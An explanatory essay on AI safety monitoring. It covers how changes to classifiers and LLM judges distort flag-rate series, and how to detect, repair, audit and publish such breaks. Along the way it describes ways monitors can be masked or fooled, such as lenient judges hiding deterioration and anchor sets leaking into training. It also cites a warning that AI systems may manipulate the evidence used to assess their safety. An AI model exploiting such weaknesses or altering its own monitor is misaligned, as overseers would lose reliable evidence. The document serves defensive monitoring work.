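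Supervisors in focus groups offered one explanation, which was that interviewers on the main survey each had more households and so less time to pursue people who didn't respond. The samples also had different designs, and people may behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment.

Having both versions of a classifier score the same transcripts removes this risk. The risk returns if the operator tries the new version in a pilot region, or if a new rating vendor puts its best people on the trial. The operator should then swap the arrangement halfway through, as the survey did. Even with the swap, Polivka and Miller had to assume that each method worked the same way before and after January 1994, because they could not separate all the effects using the data.

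The redesign did change many of the detailed figures behind the total. It raised the unemployment rate of men aged 65 and over by an estimated 69%, and the share of unemployed people counted as re-entering the job market by 31%. The Bureau did not revise its published figures, but Polivka and Miller supplied adjustment factors for people comparing figures across the break. For comparisons over long periods, they recommend multiplying, so that the adjustment scales with the level of the series. Multiplying is reasonable for flag rates only if real and false flags change by similar proportions.

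### When the model and the monitor change together

When one release changes both the model and the monitor, the change in the published flag rate reflects both. To separate the two effects, the operator needs flag rates for both models under both monitors. In this invented example, the true problem rate rises from 0.5% with the old model to 0.8% with the new one. The monitors are the two classifiers from the earlier upgrade example. The old one has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, and the new one has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.995.

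| Flag rate | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.45% | 0.97% |
| New model | 1.71% | 1.26% |

The published rate would fall from 1.45% to 1.26%, even though problems have become 60% more common. Within each column, where the monitor stays the same, the rate rises by 0.27 points with the old monitor and 0.28 with the new one. Within each row, the new monitor's rate is almost half a point lower than the old one's. Because both columns show a similar rise, the operator can be fairly confident that the model got worse.

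They will not always agree. Suppose the new model writes longer answers, and the old monitor reads only the beginning of each one, so it catches half of the new model's problems. The lower left cell drops to about 1.39%. The old monitor now suggests a slight improvement while the new monitor suggests a deterioration, so the operator knows to look for the reason.

What the operator loses depends on which cell is missing:

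| Missing cell | What the operator can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Old model, old monitor | Connect the comparison to the published history |
| Old model, new monitor | Give the new monitor a baseline from before the release |
| New model, old monitor | Continue the old series past the release, or notice that the old monitor misreads the new model |
| New model, new monitor | Set an alarm line for the system that is about to go live |

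If the monitors' effects add up, the operator can estimate any cell from the other three. Without the lower left cell, the estimate would be 1.45 + 1.26 − 0.97, or about 1.73%. That is close to the 1.71% in the table but far from the 1.39% in the long-answers case, and the operator could not detect the error from the other three cells. The two published cells alone are not enough to make even this estimate.

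Stored transcripts supply the top row, but the bottom row needs conversations with the new model. Replaying old prompts is easy and works for single questions, but in a long conversation the user's later messages respond to what the old model said, so the replay soon stops making sense. A better method is to give a random share of users the new model for a few weeks and have both monitors score both groups. Because the two models are then compared on different conversations, the comparison needs larger samples. With 20,000 conversations in each group, the 0.27-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 0.12, so the evidence for it would be rather weak.

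### Repairing a series afterwards

Sometimes nobody ran the old and new instruments side by side, and the transcripts are gone. Climate scientists often face a similar problem, because weather stations move, thermometers get replaced, and observers change the hour at which they read them. The hour matters because an observer who resets a maximum thermometer on a hot afternoon may record the same heat again as the next day's maximum. Scientists estimate the resulting jumps in the record and remove them, which is called homogenisation.

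Menne and Williams (2009) compare each station's temperatures with those of its neighbours. Real weather affects the whole area, so subtracting one station's temperatures from another's largely removes it. If a station's temperatures jump relative to many neighbours at once, the cause is probably local to that station. The algorithm uses station histories where they exist, is designed to distinguish sudden shifts from gradual trends, and adjusts the record when it can estimate the size of a shift reliably.

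An AI operator could treat products or regions as neighbours. Suppose one product gets a new classifier and its flag rate jumps from 1.40% to 1.90%, while the rates for four similar products still using the old classifier stay level. The operator would then add 0.50 points to all of the first product's earlier values. If the operator upgrades every product at once, it has no neighbours to compare with, so a staggered rollout is worth having even when nobody expects to need the comparison.

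The repair can erase a real change. Suppose the classifier caused 0.40 points of that jump, and an increase in harmful use of that product in the same week caused the other 0.10. The repaired series is flat, so it no longer shows the increase. Comparison with the neighbours can't separate the two causes, because both affected only this product. Removing gradual trends is riskier still, because slowly worsening behaviour looks just like slow drift in the instrument. The climate method is more reliable than its AI counterpart would be, because weather rarely changes in one place and nowhere nearby, but harmful use can easily change in a single product.

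Corrections for instrument changes can go wrong even in climate science. Menne, Williams and Vose (2009) report in *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2* that the first version of the US record apparently overcorrected for the change from glass thermometers to electronic ones. Partly for that reason, minimum temperatures rise somewhat more slowly in the second version.

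Repairs can also account for a noticeable part of the final result. Chan et al. (2024) calculate that homogenisation adds 0.16°C per century (95% interval 0.12 to 0.19) to the 1880–2022 trend in land temperatures. Adjustments that large make people suspicious. Vose, Williams and colleagues (2003) report in *An evaluation of the time of observation bias adjustment* that a paper the year before had suggested the corrections for observation time made US trends "spuriously" warm.

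The best answer to such a charge is to compare the repaired record with one that the repair did not touch. *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network* (Vose, Applequist and colleagues, 2012) found a trend of 0.327°C per decade in the adjusted US record for 1979–2008, compared with 0.342°C for the average of six reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a forecasting model. *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues) tests the adjustments against the US Climate Reference Network, a separate network with consistent observations.

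A repaired flag rate can be checked against a separate record, such as user complaints, confirmed incidents or expert labels on a random sample from each month. If the two agree, the overall repair is more credible, though this can't confirm the correction for each product. The operator should keep the unadjusted series and publish it beside the repaired one, so readers can see how much of any trend comes from the repair.

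### Adjust, mark a break or start again

If the new version passes the equivalence test, both overall and in the groups that matter, the operator can continue the series unadjusted and note the date of the switch.

Adjusting old figures to match a new version of the instrument is reasonable when the policy is the same, both versions have scored the same conversations, and the operator knows how the real and false flags changed. Re-scoring the old transcripts with the new version is the best method. A correction factor is second best, and should go back only as far as the true rate and mix of traffic resemble those of the period when both versions ran. The uncertainty published with the adjusted figures should include the uncertainty of the correction. The alarm threshold should be set from re-scored weeks before the switch, not from the weeks after it.

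Correcting the average score does not make individual verdicts comparable. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one version change lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000, and calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed nearly all of that shift. But for another judge, the same kind of calibration still left 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. An operator who suspends users based on a score has to check the new version's individual decisions as well as its average.

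A series break is the right choice when the policy is unchanged but the link between old and new values is missing or too uncertain. This happens when the old version is gone and no transcripts survive, when the difference between versions varies a lot from month to month, or when a model and its monitor changed together and the only results are for the old model with the old monitor and the new model with the new monitor. The chart should show a gap between the old and new lines, with the reason beside it. A repair based on neighbouring products can appear as a separate, labelled estimate, but it shouldn't replace the gap.

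When the quantity being measured changes, the new measurements need a new series with a new name. The 1994 survey redesign also tightened the definition of "discouraged workers", people who want a job but have given up looking. They now had to be available for work and to have searched within the past year, and the number who qualified fell by half. Polivka and Miller give a factor of 0.500 for converting the old counts. The factor adjusts the total, but the old counts include people whom the new definition excludes, and their numbers may not rise and fall with the rest. Rewriting a harm policy can likewise change which cases are counted, so an operator who does so should run the old series alongside the new one for as long as anybody still uses it to make decisions.

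## Deciding whether an alarm comes from the system or the instrument

A planned replacement gives the operator time to compare the old and new instruments, but an alarm usually comes without warning. Suppose the weekly flag rate jumps from 1.445% to 2.44%, well above the alarm line. The chatbot may have got worse, its users may have changed, or an instrument may have changed unnoticed. The operator can narrow this down by checking the record counts, recent changes, anchor scores and behaviour, in that order, because the early checks are quick and any fault they reveal could make the later ones misleading.

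### Four checks, in order

It takes minutes to compare the number of conversations served with the numbers logged and scored. The operator has to repair any gap before going on, because experts who read cut-off transcripts will miss the same harmful endings that the classifier missed.

The change records are the next thing to check, and they should cover the AI system as well as the instruments. The change that caused the alarm may be missing from them. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

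A recorded change that precedes an alarm may be a coincidence. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an operator that uses ten hosted models would find a change in the two weeks before an alarm about 28% of the time, even if changes never affected the flag rate.

To check the instrument, the operator re-scores the whole anchor set and compares each verdict with the stored one. In the false alarm described at the start, ten of the 1,000 harmless anchors are newly flagged. That implies a rise in the flag rate of about 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.3 points, which could explain the whole alarm. A doubling of the true problem rate would add only 0.4 points, though, so the anchors alone can't rule it out.

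The operator therefore also has to check behaviour by having experts label a fresh random sample of conversations. If problems have become more common, the cause may be the users or the AI system. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same, from concept drift, in which that relationship changes. In a chatbot service, covariate shift might mean that more people ask how to break into accounts, and concept drift might mean that the chatbot has started to help people it used to refuse.

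*WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed AI models, runs one test on the inputs alone and another on the inputs and outcomes together. If only the second raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the method attributes the alarm to a change in the inputs, so it could miss a simultaneous change in the model. A chatbot operator can check for that by sending a fixed set of prompts to the current model and having an unchanged judge compare the new answers with stored ones.

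The table assumes that the operator has compared expert labels from before and after the alarm.

| Record counts | Anchor scores | Flag rate | Problem rate in expert labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't match | Any | Any | Any | Logging fault; repair it and repeat the other checks |
| Match | Steady | Moved | Moved | The system or its use changed |
| Match | Steady | Moved | Steady | The instrument misreads conversations unlike the anchors |
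| Match | Moved | Moved | Steady | The instrument changed |
| Match | Moved | Moved | Moved | Both changed |
| Match | Moved | Steady | Moved | Both changed and the effects cancelled, as in the masked deterioration |
| Match | Moved | Steady | Steady | The instrument changed on material that is rare in live traffic |
| Match | Steady | Steady | Moved | The instrument misses a new kind of problem, or the experts' standard moved |
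| Match | Steady | Steady | Steady | No change large enough for these checks to detect |

A steady result is weak evidence that nothing changed if the check uses too few labels. With 1,000 expert labels from each period, a rise in the problem rate from 0.5% to 1% would be only 1.3 standard errors. The operator would need about 4,700 labels from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

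Most of these checks start only after an alarm, and there is no alarm in the rows where the flag rate is steady. Anchor scores therefore need continuous monitoring, which raises a statistical problem.

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs on fresh data. If the operator runs it every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A stricter threshold only delays false alarms. Even if the true flag rate stays the same, the measured rate will exceed a threshold three standard errors above it about once in 740 weeks, so an operator with ten such charts still has about a 50% chance of a false alarm within a year.

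When each test reuses earlier data, the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between two profiles at random, so no feature had any effect. An analyst who tested at the 5% level after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a false effect in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) reports that the chance of finding a false effect reaches 100% with unlimited data.

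The repeated test of AI judges mentioned at the start has the same flaw. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams. Li also found that in the runs with a real change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

An e-process is a measure of evidence that an operator can check after every reading without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains it as a betting game.

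Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that an AI judge has changed. The judge used to disagree with the human label on 10% of anchor items. Before the judge labels each new anchor item, the gambler stakes everything on a bet that doubles the money if the judge disagrees with the human label and multiplies it by 0.889 if the judge agrees. The bet is fair if the disagreement rate is still 10%, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 ≈ 1.

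If the judge disagrees on 10 of the next 100 items, the gambler ends up with about $0.03. If it disagrees on 20, the gambler has about $85, which would be very surprising if the bets were fair.

Suppose many gamblers play this game against an unchanged judge, each starting with $1 and quitting on reaching $20. No rule for quitting can turn fair bets into a profit on average, so they can't end with more than $1 each on average. If more than 5% of them reached $20, their money alone would push the average above $1. So at most 5% ever reach $20, however long they play. In general, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. An operator who sets the alarm at $20 can therefore check the total after every reading for years, with at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm.

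The gambler has to choose each bet before seeing the next reading, but can use all the earlier readings to decide how much to stake. The guarantee would no longer hold if the gambler picked the most profitable of several bets after seeing the results.

Small winnings don't show that the judge is unchanged. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler who never risks any money and so keeps $1 whatever happens. The gambler in the earlier example would also lose money if the judge began to disagree less often, so detecting that change takes a second bet in the opposite direction. With two bets, the alarm has to wait until one of them reaches $40 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

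### Li's two tests and the guard window

Li runs one e-process on the product and another on the judge. For the second, the current judge repeatedly re-scores an anchor set of items with frozen human labels. These items stay the same when the product changes, so only a change in the judge can shift its scores on them.

All scores run from 0 to 1. Each time the judge re-scores an anchor, the monitor calculates a gap:

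gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge agrees with the human label. The baseline is the average gap over the whole anchor set before monitoring starts, so a judge that has always been slightly generous does not cause an alarm. Two bets then run side by side, each starting at 1:

bet that the judge has become stricter: new total = old total × [1 + λ × (baseline − gap)]

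bet that the judge has become more lenient: new total = old total × [1 + λ × (gap − baseline)]

The stake λ depends only on earlier readings, and a cap keeps the total from going below zero. The judge scores each item on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and each quality has its own pair of bets. An alarm fires when any total reaches:

threshold = 2 × number of qualities ÷ α

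With five qualities and a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 100. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge gives 0.50 to an answer that people rated 0.75. The gap is 0.375, so the bet on a stricter judge is multiplied by 1.125. Forty such readings in a row would take it past the threshold.

The main test monitors the product. A weaker judge scores every item and the strong judge scores a sample. For each combination of quality and topic, an e-process measures the evidence that the average has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. Five qualities and six topics make 30 combinations, so the threshold is 30 ÷ 0.1, or 300.

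If the strong judge becomes stricter, its scores on the product fall too, and the main alarm may fire before the anchor alarm does. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of further items to wait for before blaming the product. The rule gives one of three verdicts:

- **None**, if neither alarm fires.
- **Judge**, if the anchor alarm fires and the main alarm does not, or if the anchor alarm fires before the main alarm or within the guard window after it.
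- **System**, if the main alarm fires and the guard window ends without an anchor alarm.

A guard window of 300 items lasts about two and a half hours in a service that scores 20,000 conversations a week, and six days for a team that scores 50 a day. Either could avoid the wait by re-scoring the whole anchor set as soon as the main alarm fires.

The rule sets no limit on how early the anchor alarm may come. If that alarm fired in March, a main alarm in September would still get the verdict "judge". An operator has to restart both tests with a new baseline after each confirmed change of judge.

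### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, which contains chatbot answers rated on five qualities, and TL;DR, which contains summaries rated on four. Each dataset had 1,498 items. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, the change came after item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. In the main set-up, the strong judge scored 30% of the items and re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items.

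In one change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which increased most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor test raised an alarm in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 on TL;DR, typically after about 500 items, and the verdict was never "system". Two of the 60 HelpSteer2 alarms probably came before the swap, because Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% and seems to exclude early alarms.

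The other change kept the same model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when torn. Most averages fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to trigger the main alarm as well. With a guard window of 300 items, the verdicts were:

| What changed | HelpSteer2: none / system / judge | TL;DR: none / system / judge |
|---|---|---|
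| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
| System only | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge only | 0 / 3 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
| Both | 0 / 7 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 60 |

Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in the last two rows, which gives 110 correct verdicts out of 120 on HelpSteer2 and 120 out of 120 on TL;DR. (The paper reports the second figure as 240 out of 240, but its results list 120 runs.) Shortening the window from 300 items to 50 raised the number of changes wrongly blamed on the system from 10 to 29 on HelpSteer2 and from 0 to 5 on TL;DR.

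The method failed when it had too few anchor readings. With 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 items, the test detected the lenient swap in only 7% of runs. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a 50-item window, the test wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 judge-only runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and a reading every five items, these errors fell to zero on HelpSteer2 and five on TL;DR.

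The slower schedule probably did more harm than the smaller set. On HelpSteer2, the anchor alarm took a median of 420 items with one reading every 20 items, and 120 items with one every five. The alarm therefore needed about the same number of readings (21 and 24), but they took longer to collect on the slower schedule.

Li also compared the e-process with two older methods on the same anchor readings. Page–Hinkley, a detector that adds up deviations from the baseline, needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold.

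| Method (HelpSteer2 / TL;DR) | False alarms on unchanged streams | Lenient swap caught | Stricter prompt caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Repeated test at the 5% level | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The e-process took longer than the repeated test. For the lenient swap on HelpSteer2, it took a median of 498 items, compared with 130 for the repeated test. The main set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and the anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of that.

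### How far the results carry over

Li staged all the changes. The lenient swap, which the paper calls a silent version bump, switches between two named models of different sizes. A provider's unannounced update might be smaller or affect only some topics. The 60 runs also draw on the same stored scores. The runs show that the test reliably catches these changes, but two real judge changes are too few to estimate how often it would catch others.

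Li stored one score per item for each judge, so an anchor that came up twice under the same judge got the same score both times. A live judge's scores vary between runs, so its measured baseline will be slightly wrong, and a test that runs indefinitely will eventually detect even a trivial error. An operator can score every anchor several times when setting the baseline and ignore differences below a small tolerance.

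The lenient swap is also a weak test of attribution. The main alarm fires only when scores fall, and a lenient judge raises them, so the swap was very unlikely to cause a false "system" verdict. Li acknowledges this and relies on the stricter prompt as the real test. For safety monitoring, though, a lenient judge is more dangerous than a strict one, because it can keep the main alarm from firing when the product gets worse. Continuous anchor readings can reveal the change in the judge even when the main alarm doesn't fire.

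On HelpSteer2, the main test missed the deterioration in 17 of the 60 runs where only the system changed. Li created these deteriorations by choosing items that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high, which makes them hard to detect. Even so, the verdict "none" is weak evidence that a product has not deteriorated.

### What to re-score before closing an alarm

Of the 110 "judge" verdicts that Li counts as correct on HelpSteer2, 53 came from runs where the system had also deteriorated. A team that took "judge" to mean "the product is fine" would have been wrong almost half the time. Li intends the verdict to mean that nobody should trust the main alarm until the judge has a new baseline, so the operator still has to find out whether the system changed.

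To tell whether an alarm comes from the system or the instrument, the operator takes random samples of stored conversations from a healthy period and from the period since the alarm, and scores both with the same version of the judge. The old version is best because its scores can be compared with the published history. If it is no longer available, the new version can score both samples.

This would have revealed the masked deterioration described at the start. Re-scoring an earlier week with the new classifier would have given a flag rate of 0.90%, compared with the current 1.295%. With 20,000 conversations in each week, that rise of about 0.40 percentage points is nearly four standard errors.

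A single judge can still misread the changed system's conversations, so experts should also label recent conversations. They should read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest without seeing the judge's verdicts. If their labels show that the problem rate has risen, the alarm stays open as a system alarm. Otherwise, the operator can record the judge change, set new baselines and alarm lines, and restart both tests.

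Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off a suspect judge may remove a safeguard if that judge blocks unsafe outputs or sends urgent cases to a person, so the operator should have a tested fallback ready. They also propose continuous tests on how often clinicians disagree with the judge in random audits. A rise in disagreement could come from the judge, the clinical system or the mix of cases, so it should prompt a review of all three.

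### When steady anchors mislead

If the anchor scores move, the judge must have changed, but it can also change in ways those scores don't reveal. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that fixed cases cannot show whether a judge is still reliable on the current mix of cases, and they recommend also having clinicians review new cases.

*Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang et al., 2019) describes how a hospital laboratory in Nanjing had this problem in November 2017. Staff noticed that several patients' results for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, did not fit their symptoms. A technician had started a new batch of reagent without the usual comparison against the old one. The two control materials used to check the laboratory's readings read only 0.3% and 1.0% lower with the new batch, but samples from 20 patients read 34% higher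 on average. One patient's sample had almost the same creatinine level as the lower-concentration control, yet its reading rose by 80%.

The controls differed from real blood samples in composition, so the faulty reagent affected them differently, which is the commutability problem described earlier. Under Li's rule, the verdict would have been "system", meaning that the patients' kidneys had got worse. The laboratory retested the samples of 360 patients with the old reagent before issuing any reports.

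For this reason, *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises against approving a new batch based on control material alone and treats testing with fresh patient samples as the reference method. In AI monitoring, the comparison on fresh, expert-labelled conversations recommended earlier serves the same purpose.

Anchors on one subject may be a poor guide to how a judge scores another. Zhang and Yang found that the new Mistral judge gave nearly all research proposals the same score but could still tell good from bad among 48 code-review items. Anchors can also understate a change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on 48 anchor proposals, but 0.73 stricter on a larger pool of ordinary ones.

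An average can hide changes even within the anchor set. Suppose that after an update, a classifier misses ten more of the 1,000 problem anchors and flags ten more of the 1,000 harmless ones. The average gap between verdicts and labels stays the same, so Li's test would not detect the change. But the live flag rate would rise from 1.445% to about 2.44%, because nearly all live conversations are harmless. Testing problem and harmless anchors separately would keep the two changes from cancelling out. Li's test also pools all topics, so it is slower to detect a judge that has changed on only one of them.

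Very small anchor sets can detect only large changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* had each judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at a day boundary and at the end. The predicted silent drift did not appear, but a small shift could easily go undetected with only 12 essays. Zhang and Yang put the minimum for their own audit at about 24 well-chosen anchors.

Anchors and their labels can also leak into a new judge's training data. The judge may then reproduce the labels from memory and look accurate while its verdicts on live conversations get worse. Li's anchors come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset made for training AI models that score answers, so an operator should not copy that choice.

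Rewording the anchors can reveal a leak. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' results on original and paraphrased test questions, because a model that has memorised a question does better on the original wording. Suppose the old judge agrees with the labels on 90% of the original anchors and 89% of the paraphrased ones, while the new judge agrees on 97% and 90%. The new judge has probably memorised some of the anchors, and its real improvement is about one point. Experts need to confirm that the original labels still fit the paraphrases.

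The operator's own engineers can also make the anchor set less independent if they keep rewriting the judge's instructions until it does well on that set. Good anchor scores then no longer predict good verdicts on other cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same point about sealed test cases, and add that rotating the cases does not solve the problem by itself. A separate set that the engineers never see gives a fairer check.

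Labels also become outdated. A phrase that raters considered harmless two years ago may have become a slur, and a judge that has learned the new meaning will disagree with the frozen label. The anchor alarm would then indicate a fault in the judge even though the judge is correct. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors against the current standard and setting a new baseline. The operator should have the same judge score the old and new sets on the same day, so that the change of anchors is not mistaken for another change of judge.

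## Auditing a monitoring system and reporting its breaks

An auditor from outside the monitoring team has a harder job than the operator, because someone else produced the numbers, chose which ones to publish and may want them to look good. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI models might covertly work against their developers, has evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. An auditor can treat a flag rate the same way, by taking one published claim and asking for the evidence that would disprove it if it were false.

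### Six tests

| Test | Evidence to request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace one published number | Raw records, code and settings behind a figure that the auditor picks | The auditor recomputes the same figure | The auditor gets a different figure, or nobody can supply the records |
| Compare the change record with deployment history | Change records, logs from the deployment software, edit history of prompts, cutoffs and rater guidelines | Every change has a record with the right date | A change went live without a record |
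| Re-score a blind sample | Stored conversations that the auditor draws at random, and a working copy of each scorer | Repeat runs match the stored verdicts, and expert labels fit the claimed error rates | Either differs by more than chance and normal run-to-run variation explain |
| Recover seeded events | The operator's seed results, and an ordinary user account | The auditor's own seeds reach the log and get flags at the claimed rate | Seeds vanish, or only the operator's seeds arrive |
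| Look for jumps at version changes | The full unadjusted series and all change dates | Each such jump has a measured size and a mark on the chart | The operator presented the jump as a change in the AI system |
| Check who can alter both the system and its monitor | Access lists and approval logs, including those for automated accounts | Nobody can change both without another person's approval | One person or AI agent can |

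An auditor who works back from a published number finds only the records that were counted. To find missing records, the auditor also has to work forwards, for example by sampling 60 conversations from the billing records and looking for each one in the log. If all 60 are there, the log is probably missing less than 5% of conversations. Sometimes a company finds a gap just by preparing records for an outsider, as Anthropic did when it found the missed cybersecurity transcripts described earlier while preparing files for the evaluator METR.

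The auditor has to get the deployment history from the software that installs the changes, because people who forgot to record a change will probably forget to mention it too. Even a complete history won't show a fault that was present from the first day, like the one in Anthropic's biological-weapons monitoring, so the auditor should also compare the declared coverage with the current settings on every platform.

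A blind random sample works well for finding false flags but poorly for finding missed problems. In the baseline week, the classifier missed 10 problems among 19,711 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would more likely than not contain none of the 10, and that result would show only that sensitivity was above about 60%. The auditor can learn more from the same amount of reading by drawing most of the sample from conversations that scored just under the cutoff, then weighting the results to match the traffic.

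For the fifth test, suppose a year of weekly figures has 51 week-to-week steps, and the operator changed an instrument at four of them. If three of those four are among the year's five largest steps, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a match this close only about once in 540 times. A smooth series doesn't automatically pass. In the masked deterioration, the two changes nearly cancelled out, so the auditor should ask for the overlap results of every change, including those where the chart stayed level.

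The access test has to cover AI agents as well as people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies may be able to manipulate "the evidence used to assess their safety". An agent that can edit both the chatbot's instructions and the judge's instructions fails the test, even if it has never misused that access. A model that assesses its own conversations always fails the test, so a separate, frozen scorer needs to assess them too.

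### One audit, from request to finding

Suppose an operator claims in its half-year safety report that new safety training cut privacy violations by a third, citing a flag rate of 1.45% for January to March and 0.97% for April to June. The auditor asks for the sampled conversations from both quarters, their stored verdicts, the code that computes the rate, the change records, the deployment log, both sets of access permissions and a user account.

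The code correctly counts 3,757 flags among 260,000 sampled conversations in the first quarter and 2,529 among 260,000 in the second. Between the two quarters, on the night of 31 March, both the safety training and a new classifier went live. The change record lists only the safety training. Nobody opened a record for the classifier, but its release appears in the deployment log.

The flag rate also jumped that week, but either change could have caused it, so the auditor needs readings from one classifier across both quarters. The operator still has a copy of the old version, and on 2,000 first-quarter conversations it reproduces 1,999 of the stored verdicts, so it still works as it did. It flags 3,731 conversations in the whole second-quarter sample, or 1.435%. With the old version used for both quarters, the rate fell by 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.08 to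 a rise of 0.06, compared with the published fall of 0.47 points.

The old classifier might misclassify the retrained chatbot's output, so experts read 1,000 of its flags from each quarter without knowing which quarter each flag came from. They confirm 311 from the first quarter and 306 from the second. Scaling these rates to all the flags gives about 1,168 detected violations in the first quarter and 1,142 in the second, a fall of 2%, with a 95% interval from a 15% fall to a 12% rise.

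The other tests take less time. Of 60 seeds that the auditor sends from the user account, with the sampling rule bypassed, all reach the log and 56 get flags, which fits the new classifier's claimed sensitivity of 0.95. The access lists show that one engineer could install both the training update and the classifier without a second approval, and did. The auditor writes:

> The published figures are correct but do not support the claim. An unrecorded classifier change on 31 March accounts for nearly all of the fall. When the same classifier was used throughout, detected violations changed by between −15% and +12%. The operator should withdraw the claim, mark a series break at 31 March, publish the second-quarter rate under both classifiers, and require a second approval for changes to the monitor.

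The finding doesn't rule out a small benefit from the training. It also assumes that the old classifier missed the same share of violations in both quarters, which experts could test by reading unflagged conversations. It doesn't establish motive, because the log would look the same whether an engineer forgot a form or hid a change.

### Publishing a break

A notice of a series break should let a reader decide whether two points on the chart are comparable. It should give the date, the instrument, what changed (or a statement that nobody knows), and the size of the effect, with its uncertainty and the sample used to measure it. It should also state whether the operator has adjusted earlier values, where the unadjusted ones are, and whether the AI system changed in the same release. For the audit above, the notice might read: "A new classifier has been in use since 31 March. On the same 260,000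 conversations, the old version flags 1.435% and the new one flags 0.973%. Earlier values are unadjusted. The chatbot was retrained the same night."

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy that could serve as a template for recording changes to a monitoring system. Each entry has a date and an explanation, and most recent versions include a marked-up comparison with the previous text. In April 2026, for example, the company clarified what was to be measured. It explained that its wording about AI doubling the rate of progress could have meant progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and that the new version specified the former. The log covers the policy's text, and an operator would need a similar one for its classifiers, judges and sampling rules.

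Publishing some details of a break can help attackers. If a new classifier misses half of the harmful Portuguese conversations, the operator has good reason to fix it before disclosing the flaw. The operator can still announce the break on time, state that the notice omits a detail, and have an outside reviewer confirm whether the omission matters.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific legal duties, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system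 performs in use.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the rules for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws will apply from August 2028, and European Parliament Research, in *AI Act*, likewise expects the Act to take full effect in 2028. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it should start to matter on the same dates.

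These articles concern the AI system and barely cover the instruments used to monitor it. They do not require overlap runs, anchor sets or a public notice when a classifier changes. The technical documentation must describe relevant changes to the system. A regulator might interpret that to include a built-in classifier, but perhaps not a separate monitoring tool. Six months of logs would also be too short for a comparison with the same season a year earlier. Article 15 does require the European Commission to encourage measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology institutes.

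Some developers want to automate compliance. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, argues that the Act's demand for continuous risk management doesn't fit one-off audits, and built a system in which AI judges score a chatbot's answers against legal criteria as they appear. On 49 test cases, four small models agreed with the reference labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The sample is small, but a compliance score from such judges would need the same six tests as any flag rate.

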